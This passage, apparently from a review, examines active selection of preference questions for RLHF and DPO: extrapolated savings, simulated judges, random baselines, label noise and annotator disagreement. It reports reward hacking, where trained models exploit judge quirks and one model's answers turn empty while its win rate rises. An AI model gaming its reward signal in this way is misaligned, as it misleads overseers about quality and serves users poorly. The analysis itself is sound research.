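A comparison with online RLHF, which picks two of the same sixteen responses at random, isolates the effect of choosing the pair. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves and attribute "enormous gains" to both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration, but they don't state how many answers choosing the pair saves by itself. If online training alone saved four fifths of the answers, for example, choosing the pairs would only halve the number still needed.

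Both online methods also get extra training out of each answer. After every batch, the reward model scores all sixteen responses to a prompt, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as well as on the pair in the question. It also trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to 64 more prompts, for which the pipeline asks no questions. Information-directed exploration therefore uses both of the opposing rules from the previous section. It asks about disputed pairs, which teach the reward model most, and trains the language model on pairs with wide gaps, which need no human answers.

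Offline RLHF is also a weak baseline. Asghari and colleagues note that researchers already knew that periodic retraining works better. Their periodic version first retrained at 25,600 answers, so at 20,000 it was still identical to offline RLHF. They also say they did not try to describe their algorithms in enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million answers, their method would match offline RLHF with a billion. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the same form to each method:

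w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n answers, a is the number of answers at which the curve passes 50%, and b controls how fast the model improves. The second term is the share of comparisons the trained model loses. If b were 0.3, ten times as many answers would halve that share.

When two such curves have different values of b, the saving grows with the number of answers, in proportion to

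n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

where b₁ belongs to the new method and b₂ to offline RLHF. The text gives no values for either, but we can work backwards from the savings. Growth from about 10 times at 20,000 answers to 1,000 times at a million implies that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million answers would be about 230 times, and if it were 2.6, about 5,200 times.

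The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 answers in the experiment. It depends as much on how slowly offline RLHF improves as on how quickly the new method does, because a slightly flatter offline curve would make the thousandfold saving much larger.

### Smaller experiments with DPO

Melikidze and colleagues report that their selection rules need as little as one-sixth of the data. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on subsets of the pairs each rule selected. The model scored higher with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, or about a third fewer. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs also did well eventually, but only in large numbers.

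With DPO, DRTS beat random pairs by an average of 0.081 across four benchmarks. More than half of that, 0.046, came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses. A truthfulness test contributed 0.022, and tests of mathematics and instruction following together contributed only 0.013.

The count of answers also leaves out earlier preference data. The ensemble that chose the pairs used Skywork Reward V2, an existing reward model already trained on such data. A team working in a language or specialist field without such a model might save less. DeltaQwen, which requires no answers, still did slightly better with DPO.

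Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO, their gradient-based rule, with far fewer answers. In each round they drew 1,000 prompts, had the current model write three responses to each, and chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 comparisons. They trained models with 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and answer questions at length. Public reward models, which other researchers had trained on human choices, judged the chosen comparisons and later scored the finished models' responses to 100 prompts per task.

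ActiveDPO had higher average scores than random choice and two earlier active methods. One of those, Muldrew's, did worse than random choice on the 7-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many human answers ActiveDPO's lead would save. They expect the lead to shrink with larger models and noisier data, and on one task with the largest model it had nearly disappeared by the last round.

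A side experiment supports their argument that each model needs its own questions. They fine-tuned two copies of the smallest model on different example answers, then trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best result for one copy and the worst for the other. So a saving measured on one model may not carry over if a team reuses the questions chosen for it on another.

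### Letting the model answer the easy questions

A pipeline can also save human answers by filling some of them in itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) introduced a method called ADPO, which collects a human answer when the model is uncertain which response people prefer and trains on the model's own prediction when it is confident.

ADPO was tested on the roughly 62,000 comparisons used to train Zephyr, an openly available chat model. It used about half of the answers and scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard benchmarks than DPO with all of them. ADPO still trained on the other comparisons, but without their answers. The answers came from an existing dataset, and Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr among the models trained on data judged by a language model.

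Ji and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of questions for a simplified version, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of d features. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, it needs at most

d² / Δ²

questions, where Δ is the smallest gap in score between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. The limit does not grow with the number of prompts. Halving the gap, however, quadruples it. The proof does not cover ADPO's use of its own predictions, because the simplified algorithm learns nothing from the comparisons it doesn't ask about.

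*CoAct* (published in July 2026) takes the same idea further, for problems with a definite answer. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the program counts how many reach the same final answer. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. If most of the solutions agree, the program usually trusts this label. Checks go to two kinds of problem:

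- those on which the eight solutions agree least;
- those on which they agree well but which look unlike the problems that the model has already solved correctly, because a model can make the same mistake eight times.

The second check found many errors. In the last round, more than 80% of the labels it picked out were wrong. The program also has the model write new problems similar to those it got right, and labels them the same way.

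The researchers compared CoAct with random selection over four rounds of 300 checks, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They also ran a version of CoAct without the self-labelled data or the new problems, which isolates the effect of choosing what to check. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved after the last round.

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | WebInstruct (physics) |
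|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random selection | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Chosen checks only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Full CoAct | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

On school mathematics, CoAct with 300 checks (32.0%) did slightly better than random selection with 900 (31.3%). But choosing what to check accounts for only 1.8 points of its final 9-point lead, and self-labelling and new problems account for the rest. On competition mathematics, choosing what to check gained nothing by itself, and the full method did worse than random selection in the first round, probably because the model solved so few problems that its own labels were unreliable. The choice of checks produced most of the lead only in physics.

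GPT-5 did the checking and was given the correct answers. The results were similar when it had to rely on its own judgement, and the researchers conclude that a strong language model can substitute for people. This holds for checking sums, but it has little bearing on whether GPT-5 would choose the same apology letter or holiday plan as the person who asked for it.

### What the 2024 experiments found

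The savings in two earlier papers were more modest. Muldrew and colleagues trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the other to summarise Reddit posts. Across nine repeats, their rules raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points on average over random choice. On the film reviews, their combined rule reached 89% with 512 answers. Random choice reached 84% with 512 answers and needed 768 to reach 88%, so the rule saved about a third of the answers. As expected, the rules made no difference in the first round.

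*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* is the only paper here that used real human choices. Its method, BAL-PM, selected from about 93,000 comparisons of summaries that people had already judged for an earlier OpenAI project. To predict people's other choices equally well, it needed 33% fewer answers than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which were absent from the training data. The saving on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% when the researchers replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

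Some of this saving probably came from avoiding repetition. The 93,000 comparisons covered only about 14,000 different prompts, so random selection often picked prompts it had already used, while almost every batch that BAL-PM chose contained no repeats. Pipelines with only one question per prompt, like those of Asghari and Melikidze, avoid this waste from the start. Nobody used the model that predicts preferences to fine-tune a language model, so the result doesn't show that users would have received better summaries.

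### Who gave the answers

| Study | Source of the answers | How the researchers measured success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Win rate, from the same reward model | Under 20,000 answers matched 200,000 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters | Benchmarks, one of them with an AI judge | With DPO, 5,000–10,000 pairs beat 60,000 random ones |
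| Lin and colleagues | Public reward models trained on human choices | Average score from the same reward models | Higher scores for the same number of answers |
| Ji and colleagues | A language model, in an existing dataset | Benchmarks | About half the answers matched DPO |
| *CoAct* | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Accuracy on test problems | 1 to 10 points above random after 1,200 checks |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Win rate, from GPT-4 | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
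| *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* | People, in an existing dataset | Prediction of other human choices | 33% and 68% fewer answers |

### What does a higher win rate show about real users?

To translate a simulated judge's win rate into one among people, we need to know how often people agree with the judge. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with which model wrote a response, then

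people's win rate = w × q + (1 − w) × (1 − q)

where w is the judge's win rate and q is how often the judge agrees with a person. When Melikidze and colleagues tested their judge against human choices from AlpacaEval 2, it agreed with 62.7% of them. At that rate, a win rate of 80% would fall to about 58% among people, and a lead of five points over random choice would shrink to 1.3. The judge is not to blame for all of this, since two human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons.

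The number of answers saved could still be right if equal scores from the judge correspond to equal ratings from people. Suppose 20,000 chosen answers and 200,000 random ones produce models that the judge scores equally. If people also rate those two models equally, the saving is tenfold by their ratings too, however small an improvement they see.

That assumption could fail, because a pipeline that learns a judge's preferences faster also learns its quirks faster. Suppose a simulator slightly prefers answers that end with an offer of further help. Reward models that have not yet learned this will disagree about such answers, so a rule that selects questions by disagreement will keep selecting these answers until the reward models learn the preference. The language model will then add the offer to everything it writes, which will raise its win rate even if users find the offer tiresome. The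 experiments of Asghari, Lin and Muldrew could not have detected this, because the same machine answered the questions and judged the results.

A judge's accuracy also does not guarantee that its labels will be good for training. Melikidze and colleagues tried a different reward model as the labeller. It scored higher than their chosen judge on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a model picks the better response, but the language models trained on its labels were significantly worse.

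The thousandfold projection relies even more on the judge. The fitted curve rises towards a win rate of 100%, which a model can approach only if its lead in the simulator's scores keeps growing. An average lead of 2 points gives a win rate of about 88%, but 99% takes about 4.6 points. Language models trained this far towards a high reward model score are the most likely to produce text that people dislike. If people judged the answers, their disagreements would also keep the win rate below 100%, so a curve of this shape may not fit their judgments.

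Some evidence suggests that the simulator's preferences track real quality. Asghari and colleagues show two models' answers to a puzzle about how far a man walked. The model trained with offline RLHF makes an algebra mistake, gets 33.33 km and concludes that none of the four options is correct. The model trained with information-directed exploration gets the right answer, 50 km, in fewer words. Most users would surely prefer the second answer, though the researchers picked the example because it was simple and extreme.

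Counting answers also ignores how much work each one takes. A simulator answers hard and easy comparisons equally quickly, but a person may need several minutes to choose between two long arguments that differ in substance, and may get it wrong. Selection rules often favour such pairs. If a chosen question took three times as long to answer as a random one, a third fewer answers would take twice as much time in total.

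None of the seven studies tested the savings directly. A direct test would have one group of people answer chosen questions and another answer random ones for the same number of paid hours, then have ordinary users compare the two resulting models without knowing which was which.

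## Why does choosing questions at random often work as well?

A selection rule can fail because its scores are a poor guide to what the model has yet to learn, or because the comparisons it picks make poor training data. A random sample avoids both problems, is naturally varied, and takes almost no computation to draw. In several experiments, selection rules did no better than random choice, and in some they did worse.

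### Disagreement that barely tracked error

In 2022 Gleave and Irving tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling on real human judgements, using the same set of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that BAL-PM later used. A program drew 16 comparisons at random, used one of these rules to pick one, and revealed the human answer. It did this 4,096 times and trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on the answers. In five runs with each rule, none of the rules made the reward model significantly better at predicting human preferences than random selection did, on either Reddit posts or news articles.

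When the same model trained on the whole dataset, it agreed with the human labellers only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there wasn't much room for a difference to show. Variation between runs could have hidden a real but modest saving.

To check whether the ensemble was at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a simulated labeller. This was a reward model trained on the full dataset, and they treated its probabilities as the truth. They could then measure how wrong each of the ensemble's predictions was and compare that with the variance between its members. In a good ensemble, the members disagree most where the prediction is most wrong. The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 at best, with 42. (At 1, the variance would rank the comparisons exactly by error. At 0, it would carry no information.)

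In a rough calculation that assumes variance and error both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.36, the comparison with the highest variance out of 16 has an error about 0.64 standard deviations above average. With a perfect estimate, the chosen comparison's error would be 1.77 standard deviations above average. Choosing by variance therefore gets about a third of the possible benefit, even before accounting for label noise.

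The predictions were well calibrated, so a summary given an 80% chance of winning did win about 80% of the time, but the ensemble was bad at separating model uncertainty from label noise. This matters a lot when a rule picks the most uncertain of 16 candidates. Suppose a fifth of all comparisons are toss-ups. A random choice will be a toss-up 20% of the time. But 97% of random draws of 16 contain at least one toss-up, and a rule that looks for predictions near 50% will tend to pick that one.

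### Why the members of an ensemble agree

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too alike. Every member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. Each trained on its own random half of the data, and fine-tuning adjusted the whole network. Fine-tuning stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, which is why it needs few answers. This probably also left the members with many of the same blind spots. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into the pretrained model.

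*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes and built ensembles of reward models from them. These ensembles were more diverse and generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning, which supports the idea that a shared origin makes members alike. Even so, when language models learned to exploit flaws in the reward models, all the members often made the same mistake. The experiment used ensembles to score responses, not to choose questions, so it leaves open whether separate pretraining would make active learning work better than random choice.

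Another remedy may need less computation. Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble whose members share one large network, with fixed random networks that make their predictions differ more on unfamiliar text. Their results suggest that separate pretraining isn't essential, though they don't report a correlation between disagreement and error to compare with 0.36.

### Twenty-seven tests with online DPO

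In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), Oh and colleagues tested newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: avoiding harm, being helpful and following instructions. Each model wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge compared the chosen pairs, and DPO updated the model as the judgments came in.

Some runs chose the pairs at random, and others used the two-step rule modelled on Muldrew's. The six judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), a safety-trained one (Beaver), and three sizes of GPT-5.

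Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and the selection rule in 10, though many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. Random choice did better in all six combinations judged by GPT-5 models. With the full-size GPT-5, the win rates were 54.7% for random choice and 49.0% for the rule, so by that judge the rule left the model no better than it was before DPO.

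This result is strong evidence against one selection rule, and it agrees with what Lin and colleagues found on their largest model. It is weaker evidence against selection in general, because the rule uses no ensemble and favours pairs on which the model already makes a confident prediction. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule and that larger models might behave differently.

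### How a win rate can rise while ability falls

Oh and colleagues also tested each model on seven standard benchmarks, mostly of common sense and elementary science, before and after DPO. In most combinations the average score changed by a point or two. The table shows every combination in which either method lowered the average by more than nine percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random choice | Selection rule |
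|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Avoiding harm | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Avoiding harm | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| Following instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Following instructions | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 | −0.68 |
| Following instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| Following instructions | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 | −9.40 |

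On the first task, the rule seems to protect the model, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may steady training in fragile settings. But most of these averages probably reflect one bad run out of three. In the first row, the random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, as would happen if one run lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed. Random choice produced six large average losses and the rule produced three, so a handful of runs may explain the difference. On instruction following, the rule failed to prevent two collapses, and a third occurred only with the rule.

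The win rate can rise even during such a collapse. In one example, Gemma-2B was trained on Beaver's judgements. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 200 training steps, 10 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and by step 500 all of them were. Over the same period, its win rate rose from 50% to more than 70%. Beaver scores safety, so an empty response, being harmless, can beat a real answer that contains something objectionable. DeBERTa had different weaknesses. Asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained on DeBERTa's judgements replied with a remark about an election.

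DPO allows this kind of failure because its loss depends only on how the two responses change relative to each other. In the earlier example with β = 1, response A became four times as likely and response B half as likely, for odds of 8 to 1. If A instead becomes half as likely and B falls to a sixteenth, the odds are still 8 to 1 and the loss is the same. In the second case, however, both responses have become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to text that nobody compared, which can include an empty string.

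### Hard comparisons can be bad lessons

Likelihood displacement is a particular risk when the two responses are close in quality, and many selection rules favor such pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split about 61,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by the gap between the ratings language models had given the two responses. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 comparisons from each group. Groups with wider gaps produced better models. About half of the comparisons in the dataset have a narrow gap, of less than one point.

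The narrow-gap pairs were still useful for training. Results improved when Pang and colleagues used DPO only on the wider-gap pairs and trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the narrow-gap ones. A pair of excellent answers gives the model good text to imitate, even if the choice between them is a poor training signal.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of each comparison in a dataset. They split the dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and recorded its loss on each comparison in the other half. A high loss means the trained model gave little probability to the recorded choice. They repeated this with different splits and averaged the losses. Difficulty was stable across 40 runs with four different models, which learned to rank the same 300 test comparisons correctly in much the same order.

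Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method tends to produce longer responses, which judges often favour. When the scores were corrected for length, the gains were smaller but still large, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest comparisons depend on distinctions that small models can't yet learn. The best share of the data to use rose with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. To test whether mislabelling explained why performance fell when training reached the hardest comparisons, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset. Performance still fell. Mixing hard comparisons with easy ones throughout training didn't help,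 and neither did changing the learning rate.

A rule that favours near-ties may therefore have people judge comparisons that make a DPO-trained model worse. This fits the results of Melikidze and colleagues, whose disagreement rule improved DPO-trained models less than choosing pairs at random did. The question isn't settled, though, because Qi and colleagues use the same kind of score to rank comparisons and recommend keeping the hard ones.

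Wrong labels also harm training. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% to 30% of comparisons. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six variants of DPO designed for unreliable labels, and compared the results with ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 5% of labels swapped, four of the variants had win rates of 47% to 52%. With 30% swapped, the win rates of those four fell to between 27% and 39%, while the other two stayed above 50%. The test had only 80 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is large.

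Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the comparisons with pairs of answers with equal scores. Their method, which avoids pushing the model strongly in either direction on such pairs, increased its lead over ordinary DPO from 8.3 points to 18.5. Ties therefore seem to hurt ordinary DPO even when neither answer is wrong.

Reward models seem to tolerate noise better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2% when all of them were. However, that experiment spread the noise at random over the data, whereas a rule that selects near-ties concentrates it in the labels a project pays for.

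### Why some experiments still find a gain

The largest reported savings come from comparing a whole modern pipeline with an old one, so they are partly due to a weak baseline. A weak baseline can't explain all of the gains, though. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) includes the kind of control that much of this research lacks. In its pipeline, the current model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely split, a pair of the responses goes to the labeller. If the ensemble largely agrees, the pipeline uses the ensemble's prediction as the label.

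In the control, the program sent the labeller the same share of prompts but picked them at random, with nothing else changed. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of answers, and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. The labeller was a reward model that also measured the win rates, so this shows only that the Llama model learned faster to give answers that this reward model scores highly.

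Singhal and colleagues also tested the same Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, which has a different judge. It scored 11.7% after 27,300 answers, compared with 11.5% after 45,300 for SEA, an earlier active method. They treat the scores as a tie, so the benefit is about the same quality with 40% fewer answers.

Oh and colleagues suspect that responses written by the current model are already so informative that choosing a pair at random works well enough. They didn't test this by varying the pool of candidate responses. The candidates in AERO also come from the current model, and selection still helped, so on-policy responses alone don't make selection pointless. Melikidze and colleagues varied their pool, and their large-gap rules lost much of their advantage when it contained only large models.

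Variety in the chosen sample may also matter. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes a method that turns a small set of comparisons into written principles and puts them in a model's prompt. Choosing the comparisons at random gave an average win rate of 69.8%, higher than choosing them for high quality, low quality, large gaps or small gaps. This differs from fine-tuning because the model's weights never change, but any single criterion can narrow a sample in unintended ways.

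Noisy human answers can't by themselves explain Gleave and Irving's result, because BAL-PM reduced the number of answers needed on the same data. But BAL-PM also rewarded variety among the prompts and used a base model with 7 billion parameters instead of 417 million. We can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered more.

Asghari and colleagues also found gains with simulated noise, which they added by drawing their labeller's answers at random from its predicted probabilities. Singhal and colleagues tested a filter that discards pairs on which the reward models' predictions are close to 50%, and it helped only slightly. Their labeller always gave the same answer to the same question, so the test shows little about how useful the filter would be with people.

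The methods differ in which pairs they use to train the language model. AERO and the pipeline of Asghari and colleagues collect judgements on disputed pairs but also train the model on pairs where the reward models are confident. Oh and colleagues trained only on the pairs they had selected for judgement, as did Melikidze and colleagues.

This is probably the best explanation of why similar rules succeed in some pipelines and fail in others. It fits the evidence that difficult comparisons harm DPO and explains why disagreement can be useful for reward models but harmful when the same pairs go straight into DPO. It remains untested, because the random control in AERO also trained on confident pairs. In a related result, Asghari and colleagues found that the best version they could build without a reward model was not competitive with their online method.

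### When the computation is worth its price

Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of choosing questions and updating the model took 181 seconds with the selection rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds it took with random choice. They consider the extra time hard to justify, but whether it is depends on who answers the questions.

Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work. Suppose a person costs $20 an hour and a GPU costs $4 an hour. Each answer then costs $1.67, and the extra 172 seconds of computation in each cycle cost 19 cents. The rule would break even if it saved one human answer every eight or nine cycles. In Christiano's experiments, people took about four seconds to judge video clips. For judgements that quick, the rule would have to save eight or nine answers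 in every cycle.

A reward model needs very little computation to answer a question, so in most of the experiments described here, selecting questions would use more computation than it saved on labels. Selection could still be worthwhile when experts have to read long answers, but only if it reduces the number of answers needed. Oh and colleagues found no consistent sign of such a reduction in their experiments.

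## What should a model do when people disagree?

Every selection rule described so far treats a human answer as evidence about one set of preferences that everyone shares. When two people judge the same comparison differently, the Bradley–Terry formula treats the difference as chance. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that InstructGPT and two other well-known RLHF projects assumed shared preferences, although their annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

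Carelessness averages out over many answers. Differences in what people want do not, and extra answers only measure them more precisely.

### What a 70% preference settles

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and 70% of people prefer a gentle response, A, to a blunt one, B. With a hundred answers, we can estimate this figure to within about nine percentage points, and with 10,000, to within one. By then the reward model scores A about 0.85 higher than B, and more answers to the same comparison would barely change these scores or show which response the poem's author would want.

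RLHF then makes the model almost always follow the majority's preference, because of the exp(score/β) factor described earlier. If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.1, the odds of A become about 4,800 to 1, so the 30% who prefer B almost never get it.

Weakening the pull towards high scores doesn't help them much. With β at 1, the model writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, regardless of who is asking. Users then get the response they prefer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if everyone gets A. To do better than 70%, a model needs some information about the user.

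The single score also gives little information about how much each group cares. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which a reward model followed a majority's weak preference for an outcome that would badly harm a minority. In one of the paper's own simulations, simulated users wanted an agent in a maze to go to different places. The reward model averaged their preferences into a single score, and the agent learned to go to a place that suited none of them.

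Two different populations can produce the same 70%. In one, 70% of people always want gentle comments and 30% always want blunt ones. In the other, each person picks the gentle response 70% of the time. We can't distinguish them if each person gives only one answer. If each person judges two such comparisons, their answers will match every time in the first population and only 58% of the time in the second. A pipeline can detect this difference only if it records who gave each answer.

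### Spending the budget on contested questions

Uncertainty sampling can also choose a contested comparison far too often, because it doesn't separate label noise from model uncertainty. A prediction of 70% has an entropy of 0.88 bits regardless of how many answers it is based on, while a prediction of 85% has 0.61 bits, even if the model has barely any data on that comparison. The rule will therefore keep choosing the question about the poem, which people have already answered thousands of times, over one the model could still learn from. Ensemble disagreement avoids this only when the ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty well, which Gleave and Irving's did not.

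van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, saw this happen when they trained classifiers on tweets that people had judged for moral content. With uncertainty sampling, the classifier's fit to individual annotators got worse at the start of training. They explain that the rule kept going back for more judgements of tweets it had already chosen, in order to reduce their entropy, when the annotators' labels simply conflicted. A dataset of hate speech judgements showed a similar pattern.

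Before choosing questions, a project team has to decide what to estimate. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list the average preference, a subgroup's preferences, each person's preferences, and a compromise that works across groups. They regard this choice as the central statistical challenge when annotators differ.

### Choosing whom to ask

The smallest change is to keep one shared set of preferences but let people differ in how reliably they report it, using the reliability numbers introduced earlier. An algorithm can then choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) showed that a less reliable person can be more informative, because how often they make mistakes reveals how close two options are. Suppose a reward model must learn whether A is slightly better than B, with a gap of 0.2, or much better, with a gap of 2.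 Someone with a reliability of 50 picks A practically every time in both cases. Someone with a reliability of 1 picks A 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a series of their answers can distinguish the two.

Optimal experimental design makes the trade-off exact. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the Fisher information formula from earlier to include the person who answers:

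information = reliability² × p × (1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here p is the probability that this person picks A, and d is again the difference between the features of the two responses. With a score gap of 1, the factor in front of d dᵀ is 0.06 for a reliability of 0.5, 0.20 for 1, 0.44 for 2.4 and 0.17 for 5. The most useful annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues tested teacher selection on a simulated problem without a language model. A program recommends AI conferences to a PhD student without knowing which types of paper the student finds relevant. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper, in which case the student gets no recommendation that day. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible relevance scores and simulates future days to decide whether to ask, and whom. Across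 20 versions of the problem, each run 25 times for 1,000 steps, it earned more reward than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. A variant that decided when to ask but picked the professor at random typically failed to find the best conference.

Choosing between the professors was easy, though, because their reliabilities were 0, 0.01 and 50. With the example relevance scores that Freedman and colleagues give, the professor with a reliability of 0.01 prefers the best type of paper to the worst only 52% of the time. Two of the three professors were therefore little better than a coin toss, so choosing among them was bound to beat asking one at random. The programs with a fixed question period could consult only the professor who was right 52% of the time. Annotators who have passed a screening test probably differ much less in reliability.

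Liu, Shi and Sun tested their method on real judgements from PRISM. Their algorithm chooses comparisons and annotators together, and it allows a person's reliability to vary by topic, since a good judge of answers about economics may know nothing about jazz. They turned PRISM participants' scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the participants into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and let the algorithm select 5,000 judgements from the training portion of the data. The resulting reward model then picked one of the two to four responses to each test question as the best. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that people had given the responses it picked.

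| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the comparisons and the annotators gained 1.0 point over random choice with the smaller batches and 0.5 with the larger ones. These differences are statistically significant, but few users would notice them. Choosing only the comparisons did worse than random choice with both batch sizes. The advantage of choosing both was larger on some outside benchmarks. On an easy set of comparisons from AlpacaEval, the reward model picked the better response 91% of the time, compared with 79% after random choice. The algorithm needs reliability estimates before it can start, so a new project would first have to collect answers from every group of annotators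 on every topic.

A more serious problem is that a reliability number can't distinguish dissent from carelessness. Consider an annotator whose tastes differ from the majority's on most questions. If reliability can't fall below zero, the best fit for this person is close to zero, the same as for someone who answers at random, and the algorithm will stop asking them. If reliability can be negative, the model counts this person's vote for the blunt response as evidence that the gentle one is better. Freedman and colleagues state explicitly that their teachers share one set of values. They regard how to combine different values as an open problem in social choice theory, beyond the scope of their work.

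### Making sure the minority is on record

Van der Meer and colleagues choose annotators for nearly the opposite reason. Their method, Annotator-Centric Active Learning, first selects a text and then looks for a person whose judgement is likely to add a different view. They compared random choice of the person with three strategies:

- Label minority picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
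- Semantic diversity picks the person whose previous texts were least similar in meaning to this one.
- Representation diversity picks the person whose record of texts and labels is least like those of the other available annotators.

The strategies draw on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. Van der Meer and colleagues therefore measured how well their classifier predicted the majority's label, each annotator's own labels, and the labels of the 10% of annotators whose labels it predicted least accurately.

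The method worked best on DICES, a set of 990 conversations with a chatbot. A total of 172 people had judged whether the chatbot's responses were safe, with about 73 judgements per conversation. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 and give rare labels the same weight as common ones.

| How the judgements were collected | Majority label | Average annotator | Worst-served 10% | Judgements saved |
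|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full dataset | 59.0 | 37.1 | 12.3 | – |
| Random conversations, all annotators | 59.1 | 41.4 | 13.3 | 0.1% |
| One random annotator at a time | 53.2 | 43.2 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| Semantic diversity with uncertainty sampling | 63.1 | 43.9 | 18.4 | 38.2% |

Nearly all of the saving came from asking one person at a time instead of everyone at once, since picking annotators at random saved almost as much as choosing them. Choosing the annotators improved predictions of the majority's label by ten points, but raised the score for the worst-served annotators by less than two. With only three runs per method, the smaller gain may be due to chance. Choosing the conversations probably contributed little, because each round was large enough to include every conversation in the training data.

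The other two datasets had only three or four judgements per text, which left the program few annotators to choose from. On the tweets, choosing annotators barely reduced the number of judgements needed. On the hate speech data, it reduced the number by about 60%, but so did collecting every available judgement of randomly chosen comments. When the task was to judge whether a comment was dehumanising, the classifier's most probable label never matched the labels given by the 10% of annotators it predicted least accurately, whichever method was used.

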